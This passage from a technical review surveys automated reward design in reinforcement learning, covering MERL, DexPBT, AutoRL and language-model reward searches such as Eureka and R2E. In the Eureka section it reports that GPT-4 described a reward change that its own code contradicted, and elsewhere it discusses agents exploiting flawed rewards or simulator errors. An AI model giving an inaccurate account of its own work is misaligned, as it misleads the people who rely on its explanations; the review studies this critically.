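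A learner's failure with only the team reward also doesn't prove that it needs the individual one. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, trained rovers at couplings of 1 to 4 without any reward for distance. They replaced the reward at every step with the result of the whole episode, so an action that occurs mostly in successful episodes gets a high average reward. The same kind of learner as MATD3 then learned faster and observed more targets than with the original rewards. Gangwani and colleagues didn't compare their method with MERL or test a coupling of 7. Some rovers must also still succeed by chance before there is any result to spread over the steps.

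### How often the learner's copies survived

If selection filters the learner's policies, the effect should appear in how often their copies survive. Khadka and colleagues recorded how often a newly arrived copy survived the next round of selection, and compared this with 0.47, the rate expected if the program ranked the teams at random. The four elite places out of ten account for 0.40 of that figure, and the tournaments for the rest. Copies that survive less often than this aren't necessarily bad, because their competitors have already been through many rounds of selection. A network with random weights would almost never survive among them.

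Survival was recorded in the rover domain and three games. In predator-prey, a team chases a faster opponent. In physical deception, a team must reach one of several targets without revealing to an adversary which one it is. In Keep-Away, a team must reach a target while an adversary pushes its members away.

| Task | Survival of migrants | MERL compared with evolution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | high throughout | better |
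| Physical deception | high at first, then falling | same final score, reached sooner |
| Rover domain | high at first, then falling | much better |
| Keep-Away | almost none | slightly worse |

Khadka and colleagues think that survival fell because the learner's skills had already spread through the population, so new copies had less to add. Survival rates alone can't rule out another explanation, that the individual reward was useful for learning to navigate but misleading afterwards. In that case, the population would go on to learn coordination, and a learner that still maximised distance rewards would fall behind.

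They can't separate a bad reward from a bad learner either. In ERL, the learner has the same reward as the population. In a simulated running task, 84% of the learner's copies became elites, but in a swimming task, selection discarded 76% of the copies even though nothing was wrong with the reward.

Keep-Away is the most striking case of filtering, but the filtering probably also reflects a bad learner. The team reward in this game is the sum of the individual rewards, so the two conflict only when one agent has to give up some of its own reward to help another, for example by blocking the adversary. The policy-gradient methods also did worse as the adversary improved. Evolution discarded nearly all the migrants and did slightly better without a learner. Keep-Away therefore shows that selection can protect a population from a poor learner, but gives little evidence about whether it can protect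 one from a false reward.

### How far the guarantee goes

According to Khadka and colleagues, migration with selection "guarantees protection against destructive interference" between the two rewards. Part of this follows from the design, because a migrant replaces only the weakest team, the four elites pass unchanged into the next generation, and gradient learning never changes them. If the fitness scores were exact and the task stayed the same, the best score in the population could never fall. The scores are averages over 10 episodes, so luck affects them somewhat, but the best team would lose its elite place only if four others scored higher.

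This protects the best team found so far, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one. If the dense reward is useless, training depends on evolution alone, in a population that keeps giving one of its ten places to a useless migrant and shares its training steps with the learner. For rovers with a coupling of 3, evolution alone reached only 0.30, even with a much larger population and 100 million steps.

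A successful migrant can also do harm. If greedy teams score better than all others early on, their descendants may fill the population and displace teams that could have led to a better solution. This doesn't matter much in the two-rover problem, because a single change turns the greedy team into the right one. In a task where any one change to the greedy team lowers the score, the population would get stuck, as the Google Research Football agents did on charging.

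ERL had a related difficulty in two walking tasks that give a small constant reward for every step the agent stays upright. Evolution alone settled on standing still. ERL also got stuck there for a while but then escaped, which Khadka and Tumer attribute to the gradient learner. This reverses the roles in MERL, where selection is supposed to protect against the learner's misaligned reward.

Later work has mostly extended the method. In *Novelty Seeking Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2023) give individual agents a dense score for novelty but still judge the team by its sparse result. Their teams did significantly better on complex coordination tasks than teams trained only on task-specific scores. This is consistent with the concern about greedy migrants, because agents that look for novelty don't all head for the nearest target. In *RACE*, Li,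 Hao and colleagues (2023) also combine one learning team with a population of evolving teams, because they argue that evolution is less sensitive to poor reward signals.

### Dense rewards made wrong on purpose

Experimenters could easily test the guarantee directly by reversing the sign of the distance reward, so that the learner avoids targets, and leaving the team reward as it is. If the guarantee holds, MERL should do about as well as evolution alone. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, with MERL or any other population that learns from a deliberately corrupted reward under selection by outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from a faulty reward, but corrects it with feedback on the agent's behaviour.

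*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) comes nearest to such a test. In it, a single learner explores small gridworlds using a supplied estimate of each state's value, which the experimenters corrupted by increasing amounts. In an open grid, the corruption did little harm until the estimate was very poor, but in corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, it slowed learning badly. The learner needs to know how large the estimate's error may be. In one version, a selection procedure chose among possible error sizes during training, based on each episode's return. This worked about as well as telling the learner the correct size, and less well as the corruption grew. Selection by outcomes thus coped with a moderately bad estimate, though it selected how much to trust the estimate rather than whole policies.

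In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) went further and used a dense reward that works against the task, but they corrected it by meta-gradient. Their agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The harmful reward subtracts 0.1 whenever the pole's angle gets smaller, so it punishes the corrections that keep the pole up. If half of the 200 steps are corrections, the agent loses 10 by balancing the pole and 1 by letting it fall. Ignoring discounting, an agent that adds the two rewards together therefore does better by letting the pole fall.

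The method of Hu and colleagues multiplies the added reward by a weight that can differ between states and actions:

```
reward for learning  =  true reward  +  z(state, action) × added reward
```

The weight z starts at 1, and the program keeps adjusting it in the direction that raises the true reward. The three tested versions estimate this direction in different ways, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The agents did poorly throughout with the harmful reward at full strength, and also when another method turned it into a difference of potentials. With adjustable weights and continuous control of the force, two versions kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to the result without any added reward, and the third kept it up for 130.

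The learned weights became negative, which turned the punishment for corrections into a reward for them. When Hu and colleagues trained new agents from scratch with these weights, the agents outperformed those trained without the added reward. MERL can't do this. It could discard a learner that drops the pole, but that learner would keep training on the same reward and never become useful. The populations in Capture the Flag couldn't have done it either, because their mutations never changed the sign of a weight.

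A completely reversed reward is easy to correct, however, because multiplying it by a single negative number fixes it everywhere. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by replacing z with one weight for all states and actions. This version learned faster and better than their own three. They then made the added reward helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. In this test, the single weight did worse than the weights that could vary by state.

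## Robot hands and navigation: reward coefficients selected by task success

In the football experiments, an agent's win rate depended on which other agents were in the population. A robot picking up a block has no opponent, so experimenters can measure its success rate directly. The results can't form cycles as they did in football, which makes robot tasks a cleaner test of selection by outcomes.

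### A block, a hand and an arm

In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots, each with a four-fingered hand on an arm and 23 joints in all. Every task starts with a block at a random place on a table.

- Regrasping: the robot picks up the block and holds it at a given point for a short time.
- Throwing: it throws the block into a container that may be out of reach.
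- Reorientation: it moves the block to one position and orientation after another.

Regrasping and reorientation also have two-arm versions, in which a single network controls 46 joints. The program chooses the positions so that neither arm can finish the task alone, which means the robot has to pass the block from one hand to the other.

After each success the robot gets a new target. The episode ends at the first failure or after 50 successes, and the outer objective is the number of successes in a row. Regrasping and reorientation require a precision of 1 cm, which a beginner almost never achieves. Petrenko and colleagues therefore start with a tolerance of 7.5 cm and reduce it by 10% whenever an agent averages more than three successes. It takes 20 such reductions to reach 1 cm. Agents in the same population can thus face different tolerances, and a plain count would favour those with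 the easier targets. The score used for selection corrects for this:

```
tolerance above 1 cm:   score  =  (7.5 − tolerance) / 6.5  +  0.01 × successes

tolerance at 1 cm:      score  =  1 + successes
```

An agent with 10 successes at 4 cm scores 0.64, one with 4 successes at 3 cm scores 0.73, and one with 4 successes at 1 cm scores 5. Agents can therefore be ranked for selection long before any of them can do the full task.

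### Rewards that run out

The inner reward leads the robot through the task in stages. With the starting coefficients, it reads:

```
reaching   =   50 × new progress of the hand towards the block

lifting    =   20 × height of the block, until it is 15 cm above the table
               + 300 once, when it passes 15 cm

moving     =  200 × new progress of the lifted block towards its target
               + 1,000 on success
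```

There is also a small penalty for fast joint movements. "New progress" means getting closer than at any earlier point in the attempt. A hand that backs away and returns gets no reward for the return, so it can't collect reward as the bicycle did by circling. Only one of the three stages gives reward at a time. Petrenko and colleagues explain that if lifting and moving were rewarded together, a robot might slide the block to the edge of the table nearest the target and never lift it, because it could drop the block.

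The lifting reward is less safe than the other two because it gives reward for height at every step. If height is in metres, a policy that holds the block just below 15 cm earns almost 3 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, holding it there forever is worth almost 300, about as much as the bonus for going higher. The time limit on each attempt and the reward of 1,000 for success make lifting the block higher the better choice, but only because the designers had already balanced the coefficients sensibly.

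### What the population changed

Each population has 8, 16 or 32 agents. After the first 200 million steps, the program ranks its agents every 20 million steps. The top 30% continue unchanged. The middle 40% keep their networks but mutate their settings. Each agent in the bottom 30% copies a random agent from the top 30% and mutates the copied settings. An agent whose settings have changed gets 50 million steps to adapt before it can change again.

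Mutation can change the five reward coefficients, the discount factor and several settings of PPO, the learning algorithm. Each has a 20% chance of being multiplied or divided by a random number, usually between 1.1 and 1.5. At least one reward coefficient changes in 67% of mutations (1 − 0.8⁵).

Petrenko and colleagues list the final values for the best agent from one two-arm reorientation run. The last column below compares each coefficient with the reward for success:

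| Coefficient | Start | End | Change | Change relative to success reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 50 | 74.8 | +50% | +13% |
| Lifting | 20 | 22.1 | +11% | −16% |
| Bonus at 15 cm | 300 | 414.4 | +38% | +4% |
| Moving to target | 200 | 263.5 | +32% | 0% |
| Success | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | +32% | – |

The learning algorithm rescales its rewards, so their overall size hardly matters. The ratios between the reward coefficients ended within about 16% of the designers' settings. The largest change of any setting was in PPO's limit on how far one update may move the policy, which rose from 0.1 to 0.26. These values come from a single agent, and the coefficients may have moved further during training. But a fixed reward with the final coefficients would be nearly the same as the designers' original reward.

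### Why two arms needed a population

Petrenko and colleagues compared the best agent in a population of eight with the best of eight separate PPO runs. Each agent or run had its own GPU and trained for 5 billion steps, which took 30 hours with one arm and 40 with two. The population did better on all five tasks, and on three of them the separate runs achieved almost nothing. None of the separate runs reached the 1 cm tolerance in one-arm reorientation. In the two-arm version, the population's best agent achieved almost 40 of the 50 possible successes.

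Larger populations did better still. In one-arm reorientation, with 10 billion steps for each agent, the best of 32 agents achieved more than 42 successes. It sometimes put the block down on the table, turned it and picked it up again, which is slower but makes a drop less likely. Only this population found good solutions with a higher discount factor. That is consistent with the slower, safer method, because a higher discount factor gives more weight to later successes, and a drop forfeits all of them.

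Petrenko and colleagues attribute these results to exploration. Many behaviours earn reward early in training, but few lead to a good solution. A two-arm robot has to discover a usable grip, a way to hand the block over and a way to turn it. An agent trained on its own may never get past a poor grip, but one in a population can copy the network of an agent with a better grip.

Copying alone could produce this benefit. No ablation separates the effects of copying from those of mutation, or the effects of changing the reward from those of changing PPO's settings. As in the football experiments, no population kept its reward weights fixed, so how much the reward changes contributed is unknown.

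Some evidence on this comes from Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024), in *SAPG*, who trained on the same tasks with a fixed reward. In their method, six policies explore separately and one of them, the leader, also learns from the experience of the other five. They ran each method five times, with 20 billion steps per run shared among all its policies, and counted successes per episode:

| Task | PPO | PBT, evolving rewards | Shared experience, fixed reward |
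|---|---|---|---|
| Regrasping | 1.3 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Throwing | 16.8 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Reorientation | 2.9 | 23.2 | 38.6 |
| Two-arm reorientation | 1.7 | 14.5 | 28.6 |

The last column gives the better of two versions for each task. Robots can therefore learn the two-arm task with the reward unchanged if several policies explore and the learner benefits from what they find. Reward mutation may still have helped the PBT agents. Each learned only from its own sixth of the experience, and the whole population had half as much experience as in the original experiment, which probably explains why it fell so far short of 40 successes.

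Singla and colleagues also tested two easier tasks, in which a hand with no arm turns a cube. PBT did no better than PPO on either. They explain that the default settings already worked well, so mutation had little to improve, and each agent had less experience to learn from. PBT has become easy to use now that *Isaac Lab* (2025), a software framework for simulated robot training, includes it. The framework reproduces one of the *DexPBT* tasks with eight agents in about 16 hours.

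### A new agent for every reward

*DexPBT* tests new rewards on partly trained networks, whereas AutoRL, a method developed by researchers at Google, trains a new agent from scratch for every candidate reward. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a wheeled robot that senses obstacles with a laser scanner. The robot has to reach a goal in one task and follow a path in the other. The outer objectives are, respectively, the probability of reaching the goal and the share of waypoints reached.

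To choose a reward, Chiang and colleagues trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, for 5 million steps each. The first 100 had random reward weights, and an optimisation program then proposed new weights based on the results so far. The researchers kept the reward whose agent scored highest on the outer objective, then held it fixed while they searched for the best network size. They give 12 days as the time needed to train 1,000 agents.

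The reward they found for reaching a goal looks odd on paper:

```
each step:       −0.446
                 −0.333 × distance to the goal
                 +0.671 × distance to the nearest obstacle
                 −0.153 × turning speed

on collision:    −0.120
at the goal:     +16.08
```

A collision is penalised less than a single step of delay. If the episode ends at the goal and there is no discounting, waiting in open space can also earn more reward than reaching the goal. An agent that stops 2 metres from the goal, with no obstacle within 2 metres, collects 1.342 − 0.446 − 0.666 = 0.23 per step. At five steps a second, that adds up to 23 in 20 seconds, compared with 16 for reaching the goal. The final agent still reached its goal about 90% of the time in training, so the reward worked for this learner even though the policy that maximises it may be the wrong one.

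The search for a network size was less protected against a misleading reward, because it ranked networks by how much of this inner reward they collected. A network that learned to wait could have ranked first. The success rates suggest that this didn't happen, but a stronger learner might have learned to wait.

The combined searches improved on hand-tuned agents by the following amounts:

| Task | Where | Hand-tuned | AutoRL |
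|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | training building | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Following a path | training building | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Reaching a goal | three new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |
| Following a path | three new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |

The gains are much smaller in the new buildings, perhaps partly because the tests there allowed more time than the 100-second training episodes. The hand-tuned agents kept switching between forward and reverse, which lengthened their routes, but with more time a slow agent could still arrive.

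*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the same kind of search to four simulated bodies: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a walking humanoid and a humanoid that has to stand up from the ground. The standard rewards combine terms for progress, effort, hard impacts and staying upright or alive. Each search changed only the weights of these terms and trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time.

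Faust and colleagues' attempt at the standing task shows that an outer objective can also be too sparse. Success would have meant standing about 1.4 metres tall, which few agents managed. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably sitting or on one knee, and counting successes would have given them all a score of zero. They therefore selected agents by the height reached, much as Petrenko and colleagues gave credit for tighter tolerances. But the agent selected by height rose only to just above kneeling and stayed there. The agent selected by the standard reward stood up fully but kept falling over and getting up again.

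### Tuning rewards or tuning other settings

Faust and colleagues also ran a search that kept the standard reward and tuned other settings, such as the learning rate and discount factor. With the learning algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), tuning the reward gave better results than tuning the other settings on all four tasks, and the walking humanoid travelled 489% farther. With PPO, tuning the reward did 64% better on the walking humanoid and also did better on the walker, but not on the ant or the standing task.

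The figure of 489% compares the best agents found in two large searches, and either may owe some of its score to a lucky training run. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, reduced the role of luck. They ran each search five times and trained ten new agents with every winning combination. They also tuned rewards and other settings together. The table gives median scores on the outer objective:

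| Task and algorithm | Default | Rewards tuned | Other settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, distance, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Humanoid, distance, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Ant, distance, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Robot arm, dirt wiped off, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Moon lander, landing time, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
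| Moon lander, landing time, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

Lower is better for the moon lander. On the humanoid with SAC, tuning rewards beat tuning other settings by only 8%. The simulator and search size differed from Faust and colleagues', so the two results don't contradict each other, but 489% is clearly not typical. Tuning the other settings did better in four of the six rows, and also for the ant with SAC. Tuning both was best or close to best in every case.

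Booth and colleagues found that a reward's rank depends on the learner, and two other studies agree with this. When Dierkes and colleagues varied pairs of settings for the moon lander, the best weight on distance to the landing pad changed a great deal with the learning settings, while the best penalty for tilting hardly changed. The weights that Faust and colleagues found also differed between learning algorithms. For the walking humanoid, the weight on progress was 0.92 times the weight on effort with SAC, but only 0.40 times with PPO.

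### Changing the reward during training or starting again

When each candidate reward trains a new agent, its score does not depend on an inherited network, and designers can use the winning reward to train further agents. However, each candidate needs a full training run. At the speed of *DexPBT*, 1,000 one-arm runs would take 30,000 GPU-hours, compared with 240 for a population of eight.

PBT saves this time by judging rewards early. An agent in *DexPBT* has 50 million steps, or 1% of its training, to adapt to a new reward. PBT may therefore discard a reward that slows learning at first but leads to better performance later. Faust and colleagues found that some of their agents learned more slowly than agents tuned by hand or by other methods, and reached their best performance only near the end of training. They suspect that the faster agents had got stuck. Comparing these agents early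 might have eliminated the better reward.

As a compromise, Dierkes and colleagues used a search program that tries many combinations for a ninth of the full training time, continues the promising ones to a third, and gives only the best a full run. This takes less computation than training every agent to the end, but it again favours rewards that work quickly.

PBT can find a reward that changes as the agent improves, but training from scratch can't, because each agent keeps one reward throughout. It is unknown whether robot hands benefit from such changes, because Petrenko and colleagues charted how PPO's settings changed over time but not how the reward coefficients did.

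### From simulation to real robots

The *DexPBT* robots exist only in simulation. Petrenko and colleagues warn that the policies push the joints to their limits and could damage real equipment. The outer objective counts successes but doesn't measure wear, so gentle movement gave a policy no advantage in selection. Selection may even have weakened the only reward term that encouraged gentle movement, the penalty for joint speed. That penalty isn't among the coefficients that mutated, and if it stayed fixed while the reward for success grew by 32%, its weight relative to that reward fell by about a quarter.

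Chiang and colleagues moved their navigation policies to a real wheeled robot, the Fetch, without further tuning. It covered about 240 metres in three runs without a collision and got through a narrow corridor in all four attempts. It failed once among moving obstacles, because its scanner couldn't detect people's feet. These runs show that agents trained on a selected reward can work on hardware, but not that their advantage over agents trained on hand-tuned rewards carries over, because none of the latter drove the real robot.

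In *Scaling Population-Based Reinforcement Learning with GPU Accelerated Simulation*, Shahid, Narang and colleagues (2024) claim to be the first to use population-trained agents on real hardware, where a robot arm picks up a nut. Their program mutated learning settings but not rewards, and it selected agents by average return. In simulation, a population trained with PPO did about as well on this task as a single PPO agent, so the transfer to hardware is little evidence of whether selection helps.

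*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a method that adapts reward weights while a legged robot learns to walk. The paper compares the method with others in simulation, on a model of a 60-kg four-legged robot, and then demonstrates learning in the real world. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) reports a search over reward weights for a four-legged robot, judged by the error between the robot's speed and the commanded speed. Halving the weight on a regular gait reduced the error, and the best combination had an error of 0.263. Larger weights on following the commanded speed increased the total reward but made the robot follow it less accurately, so the search rejected them, although selection by total reward would have kept them.

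*From Digital to Physical* (2026) reports the clearest gain on hardware, using AI agents that revise a robot's training in response to its results. Across four tasks in two laboratories, the average success rate rose from 0.53 to 0.64 in simulation and from 0.51 to 0.68 on real robots. But the improvement can't be credited to reward selection, because the agents could change much more than reward coefficients and the policies were trained further on data from real robots.

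Most of these methods select by success in a simulator, which is only a substitute for success in the real world. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that, for robots learning from both simulated and real data, success on the real robot generally rose with success in simulation as training went on, though not perfectly. When the two differ, selection can favour a policy that exploits an error in the simulator, as the football agents exploited the built-in team's trouble with offside.

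## Reward programs written by language models and kept or dropped by results

The searches for robot hands and navigation adjusted the weights of reward terms that people had written, but couldn't add or rewrite terms. Niekum's genetic programming could rewrite the whole function, though he tried its random edits only on a small gridworld. Language models that write code have since made this kind of search practical for complex robots, because they can base each edit on a description of the task and the results of earlier attempts.

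### One round of Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots as short Python programs. GPT-4 is given a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available measurements, such as fingertip positions, but not the human-written reward. The search then repeats four steps.

1. Write. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Each returns the total reward and also the value of every term in it.
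2. Train. Every program that runs without errors trains a new agent with PPO.
3. Select. A task score that people have written, such as whether a drawer is open, ranks the agents. Only the program behind the best agent goes forward.
4. Report. The next prompt contains the winning program, with the task score and the value of each term at regular points during training. It also contains advice. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite everything. If a term hardly changes, it should rescale, rewrite or drop that term.

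A search lasts five rounds and returns the best program from any of them. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 programs, compared with 1,000 candidates in AutoRL. GPT-4 supplies the mutations but doesn't learn, since only its prompt changes. As in AutoRL, each reward stays fixed while an agent trains on it.

### Replacing a term that misleads

In some of their experiments, Ma and colleagues put a human-written reward in place of the first round. One of these rewards contains a term that probably worked against the task. A robot has to hold a kettle in its right hand and a bucket in its left, and bring the kettle's spout to the bucket. In simplified form:

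```
k = distances of the right hand's five fingers from the kettle's handle, added up
b = distances of the left hand's five fingers from the bucket's handle, added up
d = distance from the spout to the bucket's handle

human-written reward:
    pour   = 0.5 − 2·d   if k < 0.7 and b < 0.7, otherwise 0
    reward = 1 + pour − k − b

training log:
    pour       between −0.06 and 0.12
    k          0.41 on average
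    b          0.88 on average
    success    never above 0.01

replacement written by GPT-4:
    pour   = 1 − d       if k < 0.7 and b < 0.7, otherwise 0
    reward = 5·pour − 3·(1 − e^(−0.1·k)) − 2·(1 − e^(−0.1·b))
```

The original pouring term is negative whenever the spout is more than 25 cm from the bucket. With the spout 40 cm away, an agent gets −0.3 from this term if it grips both handles and 0 if it keeps one hand back. The log is consistent with the agent avoiding this penalty, because the right hand closed in on the kettle while the left stayed, on average, just outside the limit of 0.7. With the replacement term, the same grip at 40 cm earns 5 × 0.6 = 3. Ma and colleagues report success rates of 0.11 for the human-written reward and 0.91 for the best program after one round of changes.

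GPT-4's own diagnosis was vaguer than this. The model wrote that the pouring term was small and success was near zero, and it proposed a higher reward for bringing the kettle and bucket together. It didn't mention the penalty for gripping, although its new formula removed that penalty at any distance below a metre.

In another example, GPT-4's explanation contradicts its code. Two hands have to pass an object from one palm to the other, and the log showed that the term for the object's rotation hardly moved during training. GPT-4 announced that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term alone. Written as one exponential, the change was:

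```
before:   exp( −10·distance   − 0.2·rotation )
after:    exp( −12.5·distance − 0.1·rotation )
```

The new program halves the influence of rotation and increases the influence of distance. Success still rose from 0.33 to 0.64, plausibly because the task score depends only on whether the object comes within 3 cm of its target. Because programs are kept or dropped based on training results, a wrong explanation does no direct harm, but it is a poor guide to why the new reward works.

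### Results against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the researchers who had built the tasks. Eureka's rewards did at least as well on 24 tasks (83%), which were all nine in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in the other. The average improvement was 52%. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results wouldn't dominate this average. A score of 1 equals the result of the human-written reward.

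Eureka's reported reward was the best from five separate searches, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. But it was also at a disadvantage because PPO ran with settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards. Booth and colleagues found that such settings can change a reward's rank.

In one ablation, the training log in the prompt included the task score but not the values of the separate reward terms. This lowered the average result on the nine-task benchmark by 28.6%, with larger losses for robots with more joints. Results also fell with GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most of the nine tasks.

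### Keeping more than one parent

Eureka builds each round only on the best program from the previous round. If a round produces nothing as good as the program it started from, the next round starts from a worse one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a simple remedy, which is to return to the best program from any earlier round. Two other methods keep a population of rewards.

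*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) divides the population into 13 groups and produces 16 new programs in each of seven generations. Half the time, GPT-4 changes a single term of one parent (mutation). Otherwise it combines the most successful terms of two parents (crossover). Better programs are more likely to become parents, and a new program joins its group if it scores at least the group's average. In a test on simulated driving, using both operations worked best, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone.

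Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, keep a pool of only the five best programs found so far and use three prompts. They ask the language model for new terms unlike those in the pool, for cautious changes to the best program, such as smoothing or rescaling its terms, or for a combination of the best program with another from the pool. They use mostly the first prompt at the start of the search and only the other two at the end.

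The comparison in *R2E* has better controls than most. Every method used the same language model, Qwen3-Max, and tested 80 programs, and the final rewards each trained agents with five random seeds. The seed fixes the chance events in a training run. RF-Agent, one of the rivals, treats reward design as a tree search. The table shows three of the six tasks in one benchmark, with the standard deviation over seeds:

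| Reward | Ant, running speed | Opening a cabinet | Turning an object in the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score alone | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.00 |
| Human-written | 6.33 ± 0.32 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 6.94 ± 1.34 |
| Eureka | 6.59 ± 0.26 | 0.38 ± 0.22 | 4.93 ± 2.32 |
| REvolve, automatic scoring | 4.43 ± 1.17 | 0.72 ± 0.15 | 8.16 ± 1.66 |
| RF-Agent | 6.72 ± 0.28 | 0.82 ± 0.16 | 7.97 ± 3.58 |
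| R2E | 7.26 ± 0.46 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 8.96 ± 1.42 |

R2E had the highest average normalised score across all six tasks, at 2.49 times the human-written result. More than half of that figure comes from the cabinet task, where policies trained with the human-written reward rarely open the cabinet. Without that task, the averages are 1.13 for Eureka, 1.19 for REvolve, 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.36 for R2E. The order stays the same, but the differences are much smaller.

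Eureka also did worse here than the human-written reward at turning an object in the hand, though Ma and colleagues had found it at least as good on this task. The new test used a different language model and ran one search of 80 programs, while Ma and colleagues reported the best of five such searches. A single search is evidently much less dependable than one would expect from the headline figure of 83%.

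Some of R2E's lead over Eureka may come from its prompts and not from its memory. But Chang and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply when the search could build only on the previous round's best program. Enlarging the memory from five programs to 16 lowered the ant's result to 3.84 ± 3.04, well below that of the human-written reward. The larger memory admits weaker programs, which then become parents of new ones.

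### More rounds or more attempts

To test whether writing many programs could replace feedback, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 in a single round. The best of them did worse on both benchmarks than the best after two rounds of 16.

The R2E experiments allow further comparisons at roughly equal numbers of training runs. The Pen task, in which two hands pull the cap off a pen, counts successes, and the Allegro hand turns an object:

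| Rounds × programs per round | Programs in total | Ant | Allegro hand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.58 | 0.39 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 | 0.60 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.63 | 0.65 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 | 0.75 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 | 0.90 |

The first row is plain resampling, because the search has no earlier results to use in its first round. Five rounds of 4 programs did clearly better than the first row with four more training runs. Five rounds of 8 also beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks with fewer runs, although the differences for the ant and the Allegro hand are within the spread across seeds. Feedback therefore seems to help more than extra attempts alone would. Neither paper compares a full search of 80 programs with 80 independent attempts, which would be the most direct test.

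*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search by language models while using a fraction of the tokens. This result concerns such searches in general and may not apply to searches for rewards, where training the agents usually takes most of the compute. *EvoNav* (2026), a method for robot navigation, avoids some of that training by evaluating its reward programs in three stages, the first of which uses correlation scores. A quick test like this can reject a good reward, as PBT's early comparisons can.

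In one two-handed lifting task, all the programs in R2E's first round scored zero, so the task score couldn't rank them, but feedback still helped. After being shown these failures, the language model wrote a different kind of reward in a later round that produced successes, and further changes improved it. Random mutation would have had to drift here, as in the game of tags and captures, but a language model can take a larger step, guided by the program and its log. Chang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such a step succeeds.

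### How far chance decides

Eureka trains only one agent per candidate during the search, so its choices are noisy. Suppose that 16 reward programs are equally good and that their agents average 4.9 successes with a standard deviation of 2.3, about the values for Eureka on the hand task. The best of 16 single runs would show about 9 successes on average, by luck alone. A better program with a true average of 7 would usually lose to one of these lucky runs. Training five agents with the final reward, as both Ma and colleagues and Chang and colleagues do, gives a fairer estimate of that reward's quality, but it can't recover a better program that the search has already dropped.

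The spread over five seeds also measures only how much results vary when new agents train on a given reward, not how much the reward itself would change if the whole search ran again and the language model wrote different programs. *REvolve* reports results for only two seeds, because one generation of 16 driving agents took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

*Eureka* scores each training run by its best result from ten points during training, so a reward can score well even if the agent later loses the skill. With the human-written reward for passing an object between hands, for example, the success rate peaked at 0.33 but had fallen to 0.03 by the last logged point.

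*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar loop to training a language model, but its search ranks 50 reward programs by their scores on the test set, so scores on those same questions will tend to overstate how well the winning reward works.

### The score that somebody has to write

All these searches need an outer objective. Hazra and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because someone who can write a good task score could arguably also write a good reward. The objection is weaker for tasks with a simple test of success. It is easy to check whether a cabinet is open, but an agent trained on this check alone almost never opened it, while agents trained on the dense rewards in *R2E* always did. The objection is stronger for driving or running, where an acceptable result also depends on how the agent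 gets there.

The driving score used by Hazra and colleagues shows how a written measure can go wrong. It rates the car's speed and its distance from the planned route, and gives −1 for a collision. New agents trained with the best evolved reward in heavier traffic scored 0.68, not far below an expert human driver's 0.75. But they lasted only 135 of the 1,000 steps on average, whereas the human drove all 1,000. If the score is an average over steps, a crash after 135 steps lowers it by only about 0.01. Selection on this score would barely distinguish a car that crashes early from one that drives safely to the end.

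Their score for a running humanoid avoids this mistake by giving zero to any run that ends in a fall and otherwise counting average speed. But speed leaves out much of what people want from a runner. Ma and colleagues tried to correct the running style by replacing the automatic log with a person's written comments, and GPT-4 wrote one reward program per round. The first agent moved in forward squat jumps. After a comment about this, GPT-4 rewarded alternating legs, and the next agent waddled with its body close to the ground. GPT-4 then rewarded an upright body and penalized a low one, and the resulting agent hopped on one foot.

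While correcting the hopping, GPT-4 left out the penalty for a low body that it had added one round earlier, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it. This can happen whenever a language model rewrites the whole program, but not in a search that only adjusts weights. A task score based on speed wouldn't necessarily reveal the omission.

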